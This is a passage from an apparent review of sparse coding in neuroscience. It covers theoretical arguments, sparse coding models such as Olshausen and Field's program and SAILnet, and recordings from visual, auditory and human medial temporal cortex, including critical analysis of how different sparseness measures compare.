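Stronger predictions come from arguments about how other cells use a code. In the 2001 paper, Barlow points out that an animal must estimate how often events occur in order to learn and to detect novelty. In a dense code, no neuron responds to only one event, so no part of the brain receives a separate count of each event. Suppose an event occurs 1 percent of the time, and a neuron that responds to it also responds to half of everything else. Only about 1 in 50 of the neuron's responses then reflects the event. If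 the neuron responds to 5 percent of everything else, about 1 in 6 does. The brain could correct for the average error by combining many neurons, but the overlap would still make the estimates more variable and learning slower.

In the simpler of two models that Barlow describes, counting R different inputs reliably takes about R neurons, whereas a dense code can distinguish them with only log₂ R. This argument therefore predicts lifetime sparseness, at least for the inputs an animal needs to distinguish, and little overlap between the sets of neurons that respond to them. Population sparseness alone is not enough, because the same few neurons could respond to every input. Overlap does no harm, and may help, when the animal should take the same action in response to two inputs.

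Memory gives another reason to avoid overlap. An associative memory is a network that learns to produce one pattern of activity when it receives another. Under the simplest learning rule, Hebb's rule, a connection grows stronger when the neurons on both sides are active together, so if two stored patterns share input neurons, recalling one partly recalls the other. In *The relative advantages of sparse versus distributed encoding for associative neuronal networks*, Rolls and Treves (1990) calculated how many patterns such networks can hold when a fraction *a* of the input neurons is active in each pattern.

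If the output neurons respond in proportion to their input, the network can keep patterns completely separate only by giving each its own input neurons. This allows about 1/a patterns, where a is the share of neurons active in each pattern. If the output neurons have a threshold, weak interference does not activate them, and the number of patterns grows as 1/a². Reducing the active share from 50 to 5 percent therefore multiplies the maximum number of patterns by 10 in the proportional network and by about 100 in the threshold network. The total information stored does not grow as much, because each sparse pattern carries less information.

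The advantage of sparse patterns also depends on the learning rule. Rolls and Treves found no advantage in a network whose neurons respond in proportion to their input and whose connections weaken when an input neuron fires below its average rate while the output neuron is active. Subtracting the average keeps even dense patterns from interfering with each other, so the network can store up to one pattern per input neuron. With threshold neurons, sparse patterns also help under this rule.

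Population sparseness therefore usually helps storage, provided that different patterns use different neurons. Rolls and Treves treat population sparseness and narrow tuning as equivalent only if the stimuli activate neurons evenly across the network. They also argue against using just one neuron per pattern, because a network that spreads each pattern over several neurons can complete a partial input, generalise to similar inputs and keep working after losing some cells.

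### Graded firing and the exponential distribution

Real neurons can fire at many rates, which changes how sparse an efficient code should be. If a neuron's average impulse count is fixed and there is no noise, its counts carry the most information when they follow an exponential distribution. Silence is then the most common response, and each higher count is less common than the last by a constant factor. Under this distribution, a neuron that averages m impulses per time window is silent in 1/(1 + m) of the windows, which is half of them when m is 1 and a fifth when m is 4.

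An exponential distribution of graded firing rates scores 0.5 on the Vinje–Gallant index. A neuron that was almost always silent and occasionally fired very fast would score higher, but it would carry less information at the same average rate. Under these conditions, the most efficient code therefore has moderate rather than maximum lifetime sparseness. At very low impulse counts the index rises anyway, because most windows contain no impulses.

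Treves, Panzeri and colleagues (1999), in *Firing Rate Distributions and Efficiency of Information Transmission of Inferior Temporal Cortex*, tested whether neurons' firing rates follow this exponential distribution. They recorded 15 face-selective neurons while monkeys watched a five-minute video of everyday laboratory scenes, and counted impulses in windows of 50 to 800 milliseconds. The exponential distribution failed a statistical test in 84 percent of 110 fits. A model in which normally distributed inputs fluctuate both slowly and quickly before passing through a threshold failed in only 15 percent. This model has more adjustable parameters, so it should fit better, but nothing in it maximises efficiency. A roughly exponential tail of high firing rates is therefore weak evidence that evolution or learning has optimised a neuron's output.

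Treves and colleagues add that noise can change which distribution of firing rates is best. Neurons transmit information fastest by switching between two rates when their impulses are noisy and the stimulus changes slowly. The predicted shape of the distribution therefore depends on assumptions about noise and timing as well as on the energy budget.

### Learning a sparse code from photographs

Olshausen and Field's 1996 program turned the idea of economy into something a computer could minimise. It describes a patch of a photograph by the brightness I(x) at each pixel x, and approximates the patch by adding up patterns φᵢ, each multiplied by a coefficient aᵢ. The quantity to minimise is

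E = Σₓ [I(x) − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(x)]² + λ Σᵢ g(aᵢ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, summed over the pixels. Without it, the best code would set every coefficient to zero. The second term penalizes activity. Its function g can be the absolute value |a| or a function such as log(1 + a²), which rises more slowly than |a| for large coefficients. The number λ sets how heavily activity is penalized relative to error.

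The toy vector (3, 1, 3, 1) from the first section shows how the penalty selects a code. The coefficients add up to 8 with the four axis vectors (3 + 1 + 3 + 1) but only to 6 with **h**₁ and **h**₂ (4 + 2). Both codes reconstruct the vector exactly, so the choice depends on the absolute-value penalty, which is lower for the code with two active units. A penalty on squared coefficients would not distinguish the codes, since both sets of squares add up to 20.

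The program alternates between two steps:

1. *Inference.* It holds the patterns fixed and searches for the coefficients that minimise E for each patch. A unit's coefficient grows if its pattern matches the part of the patch that the other units have not yet explained, while the penalty pulls the coefficient towards zero.
2. *Learning.* It holds the coefficients fixed and changes each pattern slightly to reduce the remaining error, averaged over many patches. Units with larger coefficients change more.

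The program also has to control the size of the patterns. Otherwise it could double every pattern and halve every coefficient, which would lower the penalty without making the code any sparser. The program searches for the code during inference, whereas an SAE's encoder computes the whole code in a single pass.

The program learns edge-like patterns because of how photographs are structured. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, and principal components can capture this relation between pairs of pixels. But an edge involves many pixels that change together along a line, and since edges occur at every position and angle, averages over pairs of pixels largely hide them. *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) reports that principal components calculated from 8×8-pixel patches spread across the whole patch, and that much of the important structure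 in images involves relations among more than two pixels.

A dictionary of single pixels needs many coefficients to describe one edge. A dictionary of patterns that fill the patch also needs many, because their contributions have to cancel everywhere except near the edge. A short, oriented pattern in the right place can describe most of the edge with one coefficient. The penalty therefore favours such patterns, and the error term makes the dictionary cover a range of positions, angles and widths.

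In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) examined dictionaries with more patterns than the images have dimensions. Because these patterns overlap, many combinations can rebuild the same patch, and the penalty determines which one is used. A unit's response then depends on which other units are active as well as on how well its own pattern matches the patch.

In a recent related method, a penalty on activity follows from the theory behind the training instead of being added by hand. *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders* (Johnson, Krouglova and colleagues, 2025) uses a network that encodes an image as random impulse counts and learns to rebuild the image from them. The theory penalises each neuron whose firing rate departs from an expected rate. The penalty for firing at ten times the expected rate is 14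 times the penalty for silence, so the term resembles a penalty on energy use. But it is zero at the expected rate, so it doesn't push neurons towards silence.

### What a match with receptive fields can show

The resemblance between learned patterns and the receptive fields of V1 simple cells is the best-known evidence for sparse coding. It shows that a preference for sparse descriptions of photographs is enough to produce such filters, but not that the preference is necessary or that V1 is as sparse as it could be. Independent component analysis, which looks for filters whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible, also produces edge filters from natural scenes.

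The details of the match are somewhat better evidence. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* (Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese, 2011) reports that the original program did not reproduce the full variety of simple cells, which includes small round fields and long edge detectors as well as striped patches. Rehn and Sommer's later version, which limits the number of active units instead of their total activity, did. This favours codes with few active neurons over codes that only have low average activity, although the older kind of penalty gave a similar variety when used with a four-times overcomplete dictionary.

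Zylberberg and colleagues obtained the full variety from SAILnet, a network of 1,536 model neurons that communicate by impulses. The neurons inhibit each other in a way that reduces correlations. Each neuron also adjusts its own threshold to keep its average rate near a target, so the network maintains a set level of sparseness rather than making activity as low as possible. It used about 75 impulses to represent a patch of 256 pixels, or one impulse per neuron every 20 patches.

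SAILnet suggests another reason for sparse activity. In Olshausen and Field's program, updating one connection requires information about every other unit, which a real synapse is unlikely to have. If activity is sparse and uncorrelated, a rule that uses only the activity of the two units it connects gives nearly the same updates.

### Ferrets, rats and the direction of change

Berkes, White and Fiser tried to test sparse coding more directly. No one knows how high a brain area's sparseness score should be if its code is optimal, so they looked at whether sparseness changes in the direction expected of an optimising system. When they trained a sparse coding model with 48 units on image patches, lifetime and population sparseness both rose steadily, so they expected the same in animals gaining visual experience.

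They recorded from the V1 of 15 awake ferrets, aged from about 29 days, when their eyes open, to 151 days. Each animal watched scenes from the trailer for *The Matrix* for a total of 25 minutes. Sparseness fell with age on every measure. The rank correlation with age, which would be −1 for a perfectly consistent decline, was −0.65 for lifetime sparseness, −0.75 for population sparseness and −0.79 for the share of inactive channels. Statistical dependence between channels increased with age (correlation 0.73).

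The second test concerned competition between neurons. Suppose an input y equals x₁ + 1.3x₂ plus a little noise, and y is observed to be 2. Infinitely many pairs of x₁ and x₂ fit, but the sparse ones are (2, 0) and (0, 1.54). The neurons that represent x₁ and x₂ have to influence each other to settle on one of these two pairs. When Berkes and colleagues weakened the connections between units in their model, every measure of sparseness fell. Light anaesthesia with isoflurane disrupts connections within the cortex but leaves most of the input from the eyes intact, so it should also make V1 less sparse.

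Berkes and colleagues recorded 39 units, mostly small groups of neurons, in three rats that watched a film of a walk through woods. All the measures of sparseness increased as the anaesthesia deepened. Responses to a flickering screen stood out from background activity about as clearly as before, which suggests that visual signals were still reaching the cortex. They concluded that V1 does not actively maximise sparseness, and that the high values in earlier studies probably reflect the selectivity of neurons or the effects of anaesthesia.

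Firing rates also fell under anaesthesia, which complicates the result. Halving every rate doesn't change the Vinje–Gallant index, but it can change the index when it is computed from impulse counts in 25-millisecond windows. For a neuron that fires at random with an average of m impulses per window, the expected lifetime score over a long recording is about 1/(1 + m). Halving m from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the score from 0.67 to 0.80, even though the neuron is no more selective. Lower firing alone could therefore explain some of the increase in lifetime sparseness.

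### A sparse coding model that becomes less sparse

Zylberberg and DeWeese answered the ferret result in 2013 by showing that sparse coding models do not have to become sparser as they learn. They trained a 250-neuron version of SAILnet from two starting points. In the first, high thresholds and strong mutual inhibition meant that the neurons rarely fired. As the thresholds dropped to let the neurons reach their target firing rate, all three of Berkes and colleagues' sparseness measures fell. In the second, thresholds and inhibition began low, and all three measures rose. The two networks ended with similar sparseness and matched 250 receptive fields from macaque V1 equally well.

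Zylberberg and DeWeese found the same in Olshausen and Field's program by changing only the size of the initial random patterns. Small patterns need large coefficients to rebuild an image. The penalty increases with coefficient size, so units that improve the reconstruction only a little switch off. As the patterns grow during training, the coefficients can shrink and more units can become active, which makes the code less sparse. If the patterns start large, the code becomes sparser during training.

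This reply shows that the direction of change does not reveal the goal of learning. A system can reach a sparse equilibrium by becoming either more or less sparse, so the decline in sparseness in ferrets does not show that adult V1 lacks a sparse code. But the simulations show only that such a decline is possible. Applying this explanation to ferrets would require evidence that activity in V1 is sparser at eye opening than at equilibrium, for instance because of high thresholds or strong inhibition.

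The other findings are still hard to reconcile with sparse coding. SAILnet's learning rules tend to remove correlations between neurons, whereas the ferrets' neurons became more dependent on one another with age. Zylberberg and DeWeese acknowledge this conflict and accept that the difference between awake and anaesthetised animals may be another problem.

The reply also weakens the theory's prediction. In both models, the final level of sparseness depends on a number the modeller chooses, which is the target firing rate in SAILnet and the weight λ on the sparseness penalty in Olshausen and Field's model. The models therefore predict how sparse V1 should be only if something else, such as a limit on energy use, fixes that number.

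## What recordings from visual cortex show

We need measurements to determine how sparse activity in the visual cortex is, because neither energy budgets nor sparse coding models settle how sparse it should be. For decades, experimenters recorded mostly from one neuron at a time, so they could measure lifetime sparseness but couldn't directly see how many neurons respond to one image. Researchers can now record from a thousand neurons at once, or model a neuron's response to a million images, but the results seem to conflict. In one study, only half a percent of neurons respond strongly to an image, while in another, most neurons give graded responses to almost everything. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what researchers count as a response.

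### A thousand neighbouring neurons in V1

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer*, imaged a patch of V1 less than a millimetre wide in each of two awake macaques. They used a virus to give neurons the gene for a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the cell fires. With a laser microscope, they measured the glow of single cells in layer 2, close to the surface of the cortex, recording 1,225 neurons in monkey A and 982 in monkey B. While the monkeys kept their eyes on a small spot, the researchers showed them 2,250 patches of natural scenes. They showed each patch three times, for one second each time.

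A neuron counted as strongly active if its response exceeded half of its largest response to any of the images. By this standard, the average image activated 6.0 neurons in monkey A (0.49 percent) and 4.1 in monkey B (0.42 percent). Tang and colleagues describe this as ten times sparser than earlier recordings implied. These percentages are also close to the 1 neuron in 312 that Lennie derived from the brain's energy supply, although Lennie's threshold was a fixed burst of impulses, not a fraction of each neuron's peak.

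Single neurons were just as selective. One responded most when the lower rim of a cat's eye fell on its receptive field, and tests with artificial shapes confirmed that it preferred that curve. The average neuron exceeded half its peak response for 11 of the 2,250 images in monkey A (0.49 percent) and 9.3 in monkey B (0.41 percent). These percentages closely match the population figures, which Tang and colleagues interpret as evidence that lifetime and population sparseness are closely related.

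The match is arithmetic, however. Both figures use the same threshold, so they count the same entries in the same table, once image by image and once neuron by neuron:

- Monkey A: 6.0 neurons × 2,250 images = 13,500 entries, and 11 images × 1,225 neurons = 13,475.
- Monkey B: 4.1 neurons × 2,250 images = 9,225 entries, and 9.3 images × 982 neurons = 9,133.

The two percentages would have agreed however the neurons responded, because the average share of neurons active per image must equal the average share of images that activate each neuron. The small differences come from rounding.

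The typical neuron passed half its peak response for fewer than 0.5 percent of the images, so the low average does not come from a few neurons that respond to everything while the rest stay silent. When the neurons were ranked by their response to an image, the responses also fell steeply for every image. Some images drove more cells than others. In a check on eye movements, the researchers compared responses involving one or two cells with responses involving more than ten.

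### How much the strongest responses convey

The few strongly active neurons might not reliably identify the image, so Tang and colleagues tested how well a simple program could identify it from the responses. For each image, the program averaged each neuron's responses to two of the three presentations. It then compared the responses to the third presentation with these averages and picked the image with the closest pattern. Using all the neurons, it was correct 54 percent of the time for monkey A and 38 percent for monkey B, compared with 1 in 2,250 for guessing.

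The researchers then set all but the largest 0.5 percent of responses to zero. Accuracy was 28 percent for monkey A and 21 percent for monkey B, about half the accuracy with the full population. Removing the largest 0.5 percent and keeping the rest also cut accuracy by about half. Removing the top 5 percent reduced it almost to zero.

The weaker responses also help identify images. To reach 99 percent of its full accuracy, the program needed the top 40 percent of responses for monkey A and the top 30 percent for monkey B. The strongest half percent of responses convey a disproportionately large amount of information, but a program that used only those would misidentify many images it could otherwise get right.

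Two details of the test make 0.5 percent look more special than it is. First, the decoding cutoff used the absolute size of the response, whereas the sparseness figure used each neuron's own peak. When the researchers chose responses relative to each neuron's peak, the program needed the top 1.5 percent to reach half its full accuracy. Second, setting responses to zero adds noise. When the top 5 percent are removed, a neuron just above the cutoff in one presentation and just below it in the next will seem silent the first time and among the most active the second. Some of the collapse in accuracy may come from this noise rather than from a lack of information in the weaker responses.

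### Three assumptions about sparse codes

The arithmetic match in V1 is an example of a wider habit of treating different kinds of sparseness as the same thing. In 2011, Willmore, Mazer and Gallant examined three assumptions that theorists and experimenters had made about sparse codes, using recordings from V1 and from V2 and V4, two areas that process V1's output.

A code can have high lifetime sparseness however many impulses it uses, because the usual indices stay the same when all firing rates are multiplied by the same factor.

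Lifetime sparseness and population sparseness need not be correlated, as codes B and C in the second section illustrate. Like the point about impulses, this follows largely from the definitions.

Only the assumption that neural codes maximise lifetime sparseness depends on how the brain works. If each stage of processing made the code sparser, lifetime sparseness should rise from V1 to V2 to V4, but the recordings showed no such rise. Willmore, Mazer and Gallant conclude that the code is not simply optimised for lifetime sparseness.

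The distribution of firing rates is better evidence than the flat profile, which could also arise if all three areas had reached the same limit. An exponential distribution described the rates well in all three areas. This fits a system that conveys as much information as it can with a limited number of impulses, which requires only moderate lifetime sparseness. But other mechanisms can produce a similar tail of high rates, as Treves and colleagues found.

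Firing rates during a difficult visual task were also higher than theories of the brain's energy limits allow. The theories could still be right, because electrodes tend to find active cells and the brain may send more energy to the areas in use. But the recordings do show that the neurons experimenters usually study are quite active.

### Neurons that one feature excites and another suppresses

If a neuron fires steadily even without a stimulus, an image can lower its rate as well as raise it. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, looked for both kinds of image. They used electrode recordings of 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4, from two macaques per area. Each session included 7,500 to 15,000 different images, shown for 120 milliseconds each.

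No animal can view enough images to reveal everything that excites or suppresses a neuron, so the researchers built a "digital twin" of each one. A neural network trained to recognise objects converts an image into visual features. A second stage, fitted to each recorded neuron, learns where the neuron's receptive field lies and predicts its response from the features there. The researchers kept a twin only if its predictions for new images correlated above 0.4 with the neuron's average responses. This left 443 V1 neurons but only 205 V4 neurons, about half of those recorded.

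They then predicted each neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs and measured lifetime sparseness by skewness:

skewness = mean of (r − r̄)³ / (standard deviation of r)³

Skewness is zero for a symmetrical distribution and high when a few responses lie far above the rest. An exponential distribution has a skewness of 2, and Karantzas and colleagues called neurons below this value non-sparse. If a neuron is either on or off, its skewness is below 2 when it responds to more than about 15 percent of images.

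The scores formed a continuum from sparse to non-sparse neurons. By the chosen cutoff, 315 of the 443 V1 neurons (71 percent) and 168 of the 205 V4 neurons (82 percent) were non-sparse. The two areas had similar distributions, in line with the flat profile that Willmore, Mazer and Gallant had found. Neurons with higher firing rates before the images appeared tended to have lower skewness.

A higher baseline rate does not by itself lower skewness, because adding a constant to every response leaves skewness unchanged. Suppose a neuron fires at 20 impulses per second for nine images and 60 for the tenth. Its skewness is 2.7, the same as if it fired at 0 and 40. The Vinje–Gallant index does differ, at 0.22 in the first case and 1 in the second. A higher baseline lowers skewness only if some images also push the rate below it, which adds a lower tail to the distribution.

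The images that non-sparse neurons were predicted to respond to least had as much in common as those they were predicted to respond to most. For each neuron, Karantzas and colleagues picked the ten photographs or rendered scenes with the highest predicted response and the ten with the lowest, then compared them using a program trained to match human judgements of similarity. In V1, the top ten were significantly more alike than random images for 293 of the 315 non-sparse neurons, and the bottom ten were for 281. In V4, both sets were more alike than random images for all 168 non-sparse neurons. A V4 neuron might respond most to one kind of curved contour and least to a certain texture or combination of colours.

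Earlier work had shown that a stripe at right angles to a V1 neuron's preferred angle can suppress its response. The suppressing images also differed from the preferred ones in stripe width, position and texture. Simulations of standard V1 cells did not reproduce this pattern. The least effective images for a model simple cell had the same orientation as its preferred pattern, but with the light and dark areas shifted. Those for a model complex cell, which responds to an edge anywhere in the receptive field, had nothing obvious in common.

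The recordings support the predictions only in part. For each neuron, the researchers checked the recorded response to the test image with the lowest predicted response. Non-sparse neurons tended to fire below their baseline. Sparse neurons' responses could fall anywhere in the range, as expected if these neurons rarely have baseline activity to suppress. But the correlation between predicted and recorded skewness was only 0.54 in V1 and 0.66 in V4, so a single neuron's place on the continuum is uncertain.

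For non-sparse V4 neurons, similarity to the most and least effective images explained an average of 23 percent of the variation in predicted responses to 200,000 images. The figure was 13 percent for sparse neurons, and 4 percent for non-sparse neurons when random images replaced the two extremes. Non-sparse neurons are therefore partly tuned along a line from the suppressing feature to the exciting one, but this line leaves most of the variation unexplained.

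The pattern is probably not limited to these animals or models. Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *A tale of two tails*, also found neurons in primate visual cortex with both preferred and "anti-preferred" images, and Karantzas and colleagues found similar neurons in three visual areas of the mouse. What links a neuron's two features is still unknown. They seem unrelated, unlike the opposite meanings at the two ends of an axis in some artificial vision networks. In comments published with *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, one reviewer wrote that it remains unclear what the suppressing axes are and how they arise.

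### What a second feature costs

A neuron with three kinds of response can convey more than a neuron with two. Karantzas and colleagues express this through the mutual information between an image x and a response r:

I(x; r) = H(r) − H(r | x)

H(r) measures how varied the responses are, and H(r | x) measures how much they vary when the image stays the same. A neuron conveys the most information when its responses differ between images but stay consistent for each image.

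Suppose a neuron's exciting feature occurs in 5 percent of images and its suppressing feature in another 5 percent. The neuron fires at 30 impulses per second for the exciting feature, 0 for the suppressing one, and 10 for everything else. Without noise, it conveys 0.57 bits per image. A neuron that fires at 30 for one feature and is otherwise silent conveys 0.29 bits. The neuron with two features therefore conveys about as much information as two single-feature neurons, but it averages 10.5 impulses per second, while those two together average 3. Such a code makes sense if the supply of neurons is more limited than the supply of impulses.

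Noise reduces the gain. A neuron that fires at random, averaging 10 impulses per second, will produce no impulses in 37 percent of 100-millisecond windows. A cell receiving input from this neuron alone could not distinguish suppression from chance over such a short time.

The same example shows that neurons can be densely active even when features are rare. Ninety percent of the images contain neither of the neuron's features, yet the neuron fires for 95 percent of them. Whether an experimenter calls this code sparse or dense therefore depends on whether they count features or active neurons.

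Karantzas and colleagues suggest that the population may still be sparse, because an image that excites some neurons suppresses others, which limits total activity. Within each area, images that drove one neuron to its highest or lowest activity also tended to strongly raise or lower the activity of other neurons. But suppression does not make the population sparse if most neurons stay at a raised baseline. The researchers also argue that population sparseness can be high with broadly tuned neurons, provided that different neurons are active for different stimuli. If sparseness is measured by the share of neurons that are active, the averaging rule excludes this, because when every neuron responds to half the images, the average image activates half the neurons. If it is measured from graded firing rates, population sparseness can be high, but this can happen because the same neurons fire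 fastest for every image.

### When much the same neurons fire for everything

In 2021, Lehky and colleagues used a pseudosparseness index to measure how similar the pattern of responses across neurons is from one stimulus to another. For each pair of stimuli, they list every neuron's response to each stimulus and calculate the correlation between the two lists. They then average the correlations across all pairs, after applying a standard transformation that keeps skewed correlations from distorting the mean. An index of 0 means that how strongly a neuron responds to one stimulus, relative to other neurons, doesn't help predict its relative response to another. An index of 1 means that every stimulus produces the same pattern, apart from its overall level and scale.

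Lehky and colleagues calculated the index for 15 sets of recordings from seven areas of the macaque cortex, including V1, V2 and the motion-sensitive area MT. Some of the areas lie outside the visual cortex but respond to visual stimuli. The index ranged from 0.59 to 0.98. For 66 neurons in V1, it was 0.78 for natural images and for striped gratings. The neurons that fired most for natural images also fired most for gratings, with a correlation of 0.987 between their average rates. They conclude that some earlier reports of high population sparseness may reflect this overlap, and that researchers should reconsider how useful sparseness is for understanding the cortex.

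Four hypothetical neurons illustrate what a high sparseness index can and cannot establish. Their baseline firing rates are 30, 20, 10 and 0 impulses per second, and each of four pictures raises a different neuron's rate by 12.

| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 42 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Dog | 30 | 32 | 10 | 0 |
| Tree | 30 | 20 | 22 | 0 |
| Cup | 30 | 20 | 10 | 12 |

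The pseudosparseness index is 0.83, higher than for V1. Yet every picture drives its own neuron, as in code A, the model of a perfectly selective code in the second section. Subtracting the steady rates leaves code A multiplied by 12, and the index falls to −0.33.

The effect is general. Leaving aside changes that affect all neurons alike, and assuming many stimuli that each produce a similar spread of rates, the index is approximately

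V(means) / [V(means) + V(responses)]

V(means) is the variance of the neurons' average rates, and V(responses) is how much a typical neuron's rate varies from stimulus to stimulus. An index of 0.78 means that lasting differences between neurons make up about 78 percent of the variation in the table, and the rest depends on the stimulus.

Subtracting each neuron's mean removes the first term. Each neuron's remaining responses sum to zero across the stimuli, so responses to different stimuli cannot be positively correlated on average. With K stimuli, the index is close to −1/(K − 1), which is −0.002 for the 540 natural images used in V1. Dividing each neuron's rates by its mean has much the same effect, because all the means then equal 1.

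Lehky and colleagues know that normalising each neuron brings the index close to zero, and they regard that result as an artefact. They are right that it is not evidence of a sparse code, since it would occur with any neurons. But the same calculation means that the high raw values show only that neurons differ in their average rates by more than a typical neuron's rate changes between stimuli, not that those changes occur in the same neurons for every stimulus.

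Neurons' mean responses can differ for several reasons. Lehky and colleagues built a model population with bell-shaped tuning, in which each neuron also had a random amount of constant activity. When they gave every neuron the same constant activity, the index fell from 0.74 to 0.33, so differences in baseline rates produced more than half of the original value. The index fell further when they widened the range of stimuli. A narrow set contains nothing that some neurons respond to, which lowers their average rates and makes the population look more uneven. Subtracting each neuron's mean response removes the differences due to both baseline rates and the stimulus set, while subtracting its spontaneous rate would remove only the baseline differences.

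In these recordings, the index also depended on the choice of stimuli. In the lateral intraparietal area, which helps direct attention to places in the visual field, it was 0.98 for eight shapes but 0.59 for eight locations. In the anterior inferotemporal cortex, which processes objects, it was 0.82 for shapes and 0.94 for locations. Each area had a lower index for the property that its neurons distinguish better. Their firing rates vary more between stimuli that differ in that property, and the formula gives a lower index when rates vary more.

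Lehky and colleagues add that high pseudosparseness reduces the information a population conveys. At an index of 1, with unchanging overall levels, the responses do not depend on the stimulus, so they convey no information about it. Below 1, the effect on information depends on why the index is high. Information is lost if the neurons respond less to stimuli. But if their steady rates differ more, a decoder that has learned those rates can subtract them, although the extra impulses may add noise.

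The index is still a useful reminder that raw population scores can be high just because a few neurons always fire fast. Tang and colleagues' measure is less open to this problem because calcium imaging records changes in brightness relative to the moment just before each image. Also, a neuron that responded equally to everything would have exceeded half its peak response for all 2,250 images.

### One neuron, several scores

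A single population could produce all of these results. Its neurons would have different steady firing rates, which gives a high pseudosparseness index. Many images would raise or lower those rates slightly, which gives low skewness. Each neuron would respond very strongly to only a few images, so few neurons would exceed half their peak rate at any moment.

The scores also differ more than the neurons do. The table below gives the scores for two imaginary neurons. One neuron's responses follow an exponential distribution starting from zero. The other's form a bell curve around a baseline of 10 impulses per second, with a standard deviation of 4.

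| Score | Exponential neuron | Bell-curve neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Images with any firing | 100% | 99% |
| Vinje–Gallant S | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Skewness | 2 | 0 |
| Images above half the peak, out of 100 | 9% | 11% |
| Images above half the peak, out of 2,250 | 2% | 4% |

The last two rows measure responses from baseline, as calcium imaging does. The bell-curve neuron is as unlike a sparse feature detector as a neuron can reasonably be, but with 2,250 images it still responds above half its peak to only 4 percent of them. Both percentages fall as the number of images grows, because a larger set is more likely to include an exceptional response that raises the peak. If earlier experiments used fewer images, this effect would explain some of the tenfold gap that Tang and colleagues report. The neurons they recorded are still more selective than either example, and about four times as selective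 as the exponential neuron.

The methods also sample different cells. Tang and colleagues imaged layer 2, whose small, tightly packed cells are hard to record with an electrode for hours at a time. Karantzas and colleagues inserted their probes at right angles to the surface of the cortex, which samples cells at many depths, and electrodes favour cells that fire often. The calcium-sensitive protein that Tang and colleagues used responds in proportion to firing between 10 and 150 impulses per second, but it can miss activity below 10. Imaging might therefore not detect a drop from 8 impulses per second to 2 caused by an image. Tang and colleagues also identified cells by increases in brightness, so they would have missed any cell that the images only suppressed.

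Differences in stimulus size add to the disagreement between results. Vinje and Gallant, in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision* (2000), found that in awake macaques, stimulating the region around a V1 neuron's receptive field made the neuron more selective, made the population's responses sparser, and reduced the correlation between pairs of neurons. Tang and colleagues' images were 4 degrees wide and the receptive fields measured between 0.2 and 0.8 degrees, so every image also covered the surrounding region. For the predictions on 1.2 million photographs, Karantzas and colleagues masked each image to show little beyond the receptive field. They also gave all the images the same overall contrast, which removes faint patches that would have left a neuron near its baseline. Both steps probably lowered the sparseness they measured.

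Zylberberg and colleagues note that there is no obvious absolute standard for how sparse a cortical code is, and comparisons across studies can mislead even when every study reports "lifetime sparseness." For example, *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1* quotes Tang and colleagues' averages as 0.49 and 0.41, calls them somewhat lower than its own values, and attributes part of the difference to its larger stimuli. But Tang and colleagues' figures are percentages of images that drove a neuron above half its peak response. A score of 0.49 on the Vinje–Gallant index would indicate a moderately selective neuron, whereas a neuron that responds strongly to 0.49 percent of images is very selective.

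## Recordings from auditory, memory and prefrontal areas

Other brain areas may use different codes from the visual cortex. In the auditory cortex of awake rats, fewer than 5 percent of neurons respond strongly at any moment. In human memory areas, the average neuron responds to less than 1 percent of pictures of people and things. There is no comparable figure for the prefrontal cortex, which helps animals plan and follow rules. Many of its neurons respond to combinations of things, and their responses change as an animal learns.

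### Sounds in awake rats

*Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex* (Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador, 2008) used cell-attached recording to include the quiet neurons that most electrodes miss. The researchers lowered a fine glass pipette into the primary auditory cortex until its electrical resistance indicated that the tip had touched a cell, so they could find a neuron even if it wasn't firing. The neuron still had to fire at least once during the recording so that they could distinguish it from a supporting cell. The sample therefore excludes completely silent neurons, but it includes some that fired less than once every 100 seconds when no sound was played.

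The rats heard tones, sweeps, bursts of noise, and the calls of a jaguar, a whale, a frog and a bird. The researchers wanted to know how the whole population responds to a typical sound, so they did not search for the sound that drove each neuron most strongly. They divided the responses into 50-millisecond windows and called a neuron well driven if its rate rose by more than 20 impulses per second, which is one extra impulse per window. For every type of sound, fewer than 5 percent of responses passed this threshold. With tones and sweeps, about 10 percent of neurons showed a reliable increase in a given window, and half never responded reliably.

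These figures are low because half the neurons did not respond, many responses were brief, and only about a quarter of the reliable responses exceeded 20 impulses per second. Narrow tuning does not explain them, since many of the responsive neurons reacted to a wide range of pitches. Different neurons responded at the start of a tone, later in the tone and after it ended, so more than 5 percent would count as active over a whole sound.

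Activity was also very uneven, with 23 of 145 neurons producing half of all the impulses. The most responsive neurons had the narrow impulses typical of inhibitory cells, and Hromádka and colleagues suggest that they may help suppress the others. If these neurons are inhibitory, an even smaller share of the excitatory neurons, which carry signals to other areas, is strongly active.

Even if few neurons respond to each sound, different sounds could activate the same ones. *Sound feature representations decorrelate across the mouse auditory pathway* reports recordings of responses to 307 sounds at three stages, from the cochlear nucleus in the brainstem to the cortex. Responses to different sound features became less correlated along the pathway. This reduces the overlap between activity patterns, but it could happen with any share of neurons active.

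### Neurons that respond to a person or a place

The medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and the amygdala, is essential for forming new memories of events and facts. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes there to find the source of a patient's epileptic seizures, which lets researchers record from single human neurons. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) made such recordings in eight patients for *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. They first showed the patients about 94 pictures of people, animals, objects and buildings. In a later session, they showed several views of whatever had produced a response.

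One hippocampal neuron responded to all seven photographs showing the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, and to none of the 80 other pictures. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name. A third recording site responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House. The pictures that triggered each response were linked by their meaning to the patient rather than by their appearance.

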